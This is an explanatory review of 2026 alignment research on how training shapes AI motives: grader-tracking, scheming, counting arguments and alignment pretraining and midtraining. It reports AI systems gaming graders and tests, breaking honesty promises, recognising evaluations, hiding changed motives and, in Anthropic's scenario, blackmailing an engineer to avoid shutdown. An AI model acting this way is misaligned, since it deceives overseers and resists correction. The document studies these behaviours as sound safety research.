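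Such tests can also favor the wrong motives. A capable schemer has a reason to pass them, because failing could keep it out of deployment. If developers repeatedly adjust training until a model passes, the model may learn to recognize tests, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers could in principle select on more than behavior by examining a network's internal activity, though methods for doing this may be too unreliable to train against.

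Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test of whether a model follows its developers' wishes or the grader, the process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model on documents making opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other version reversed the two. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how much the model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

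They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. To finish one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

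The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend varied between them. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run, so the late version was not just more easily swayed by documents in general.

These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves the balance of motives unchanged. Højmark and colleagues suggest that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many tasks, so more training makes it more likely to emerge. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

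However, the method can't distinguish a reward-seeker, which values a grader's approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which values it as a means to something else. As long as a grader is present, both act on their beliefs about what it rewards.

### What the prior includes

In this debate, "prior" means more than the starting model's probabilities. Mallen and Shlegeris list several considerations, which point in different directions:

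- *Imitation.* Language models learn from pretraining how people and AIs tend to behave, and much of this seems to survive later training.
- *Simplicity.* One general goal might take fewer parameters to represent than a separate drive for every situation, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges.
- *Counting.* There are many possible long-term goals, and almost any of them could give an AI a reason to scheme.
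- *Speed.* A fitness-seeker can skip the reasoning that connects a distant goal to the present reward. Narrow drives may be faster still.
- *Disuse.* A schemer that only ever has to earn reward in training might gradually lose its other aims and become a reward-seeker.
- *Salience.* If developers describe the intended motives clearly and often, the AI may be more likely to adopt them.

Even if the prior decides an AI's motive, it's unclear which motive it favors. The most disputed consideration is how many networks have each motive. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the step from "more networks have this property" to "training will probably produce a network with this property". In its counterexample, many neural network classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly but get less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Training still found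 a network that got 98.5% right.

A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post also argued that a counting argument is invalid without a stated prior over neural networks. Suppose 1,000 goals lead to scheming and one amounts to seeking reward. If all the goals are equally likely, scheming is favored by 1,000 to 1. If each scheming goal takes ten more bits to specify and every extra bit halves its probability, the odds are about even. With twenty extra bits, they are about 1,000 to 1 against scheming. Some defenders of counting would count algorithms or parameter settings instead of goals, but they concede that nobody understands that space well enough to do it properly.

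Another commenter argued that speed should be treated as part of selection, since slow reasoning should count against a pattern only if it lowers the reward. Mallen agreed about explicit penalties for long answers, but noted that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before producing each token, whatever the reward.

Oliver Habryka objected more broadly that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might examine and revise its own motives, much as people do. Mallen has since agreed that this is an important omission and said that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects motives to change during deployment as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another. If so, neither the prior nor selection in training would permanently determine an AI's motives.

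The order of events in training could also matter. If developers catch and penalize an AI's early attempt at cheating, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have scored higher. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would predict poorly if motives depend heavily on such accidents.

### Pretraining text and later alignment

Pretraining is the part of the prior that researchers can most easily change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators to preserve the AI's own values.

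The synthetic documents covered situations from a set of questions drawn from articles. The researchers held back another set, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effects would generalize.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
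| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AIs. The added documents had lowered the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight before this training, and by about five afterward.

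After the later training, the model pretrained with negative documents about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. However, adding the negative documents only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

These results concern choices between two written options, and the models were too small for realistic tests of scheming. The later training didn't include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, not deception or power-seeking. A stronger attempt to train away the misaligned choices might have left a smaller difference.

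OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kinds of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on about 340 million tokens of these documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but gave it no safety training.

On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the documents had the expected effects, but the differences were smaller. On most conversational tests, the model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may mainly draw a model's attention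 to alignment, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, so in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

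Claude's constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. OpenAI's later training didn't target harmlessness, and its documents were different, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

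Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on the same good behavior can have different effects. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model always resisted a temptation to misbehave, which lowered its misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When the answers also tended to explain the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A filter that checked only whether the model resisted would have accepted both sets of answers.

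Pretraining may matter more for some tasks than for others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used small models and artificial data to study how bad behavior learned on one task spreads to others. Changing the pretraining mix had little effect on how far misalignment spread from an easy task. For a hard task, more pretraining on the competing kind of data increased the spread, measured relative to the strength of the original misbehavior, from about 0.20 to 0.37.

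### A direct test with two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a situation close to the one in the argument from equal fitness. An AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter based on qualifications and whose turn it is, with no mention of cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers with one motive or the other.

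Next, the researchers trained the models on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the examples fit both motives equally well. The documents each model had read earlier determined which motive it usually followed when the two conflicted. In tests of such conflicts, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

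Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive was enough to break the tie. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the altered charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its motives would not have revealed the change.

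The Bayesian comparison helps explain why a small number of examples had an effect. Suppose that when the motives conflict, a charter-follower would pick the cheapest crew one time in ten and a profit-seeker nine times in ten. Each conflicting example then favors profit by nine to one, and three of them outweigh prior odds of 700 to 1. The models changed slowly compared with this calculation, particularly the profit model, which kept its original motive in nearly half of the test cases after 164 examples.

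The documents also influenced behavior that the examples left out. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never came up. The model that had read the charter followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Reinforcement learning weakened the influence of the documents even when the rewards fit both motives. In Gemma 4 26B, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The reinforcement-trained models all chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time, possibly because comparing prices is simpler than applying the charter's list of rules. If so, a preference for simplicity overrode the influence of the documents,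 and both are part of the prior in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense.

Most of the results come from a single training run per condition and one simple task, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. When the researchers let the charter model reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. They could not tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them but did not apply them.
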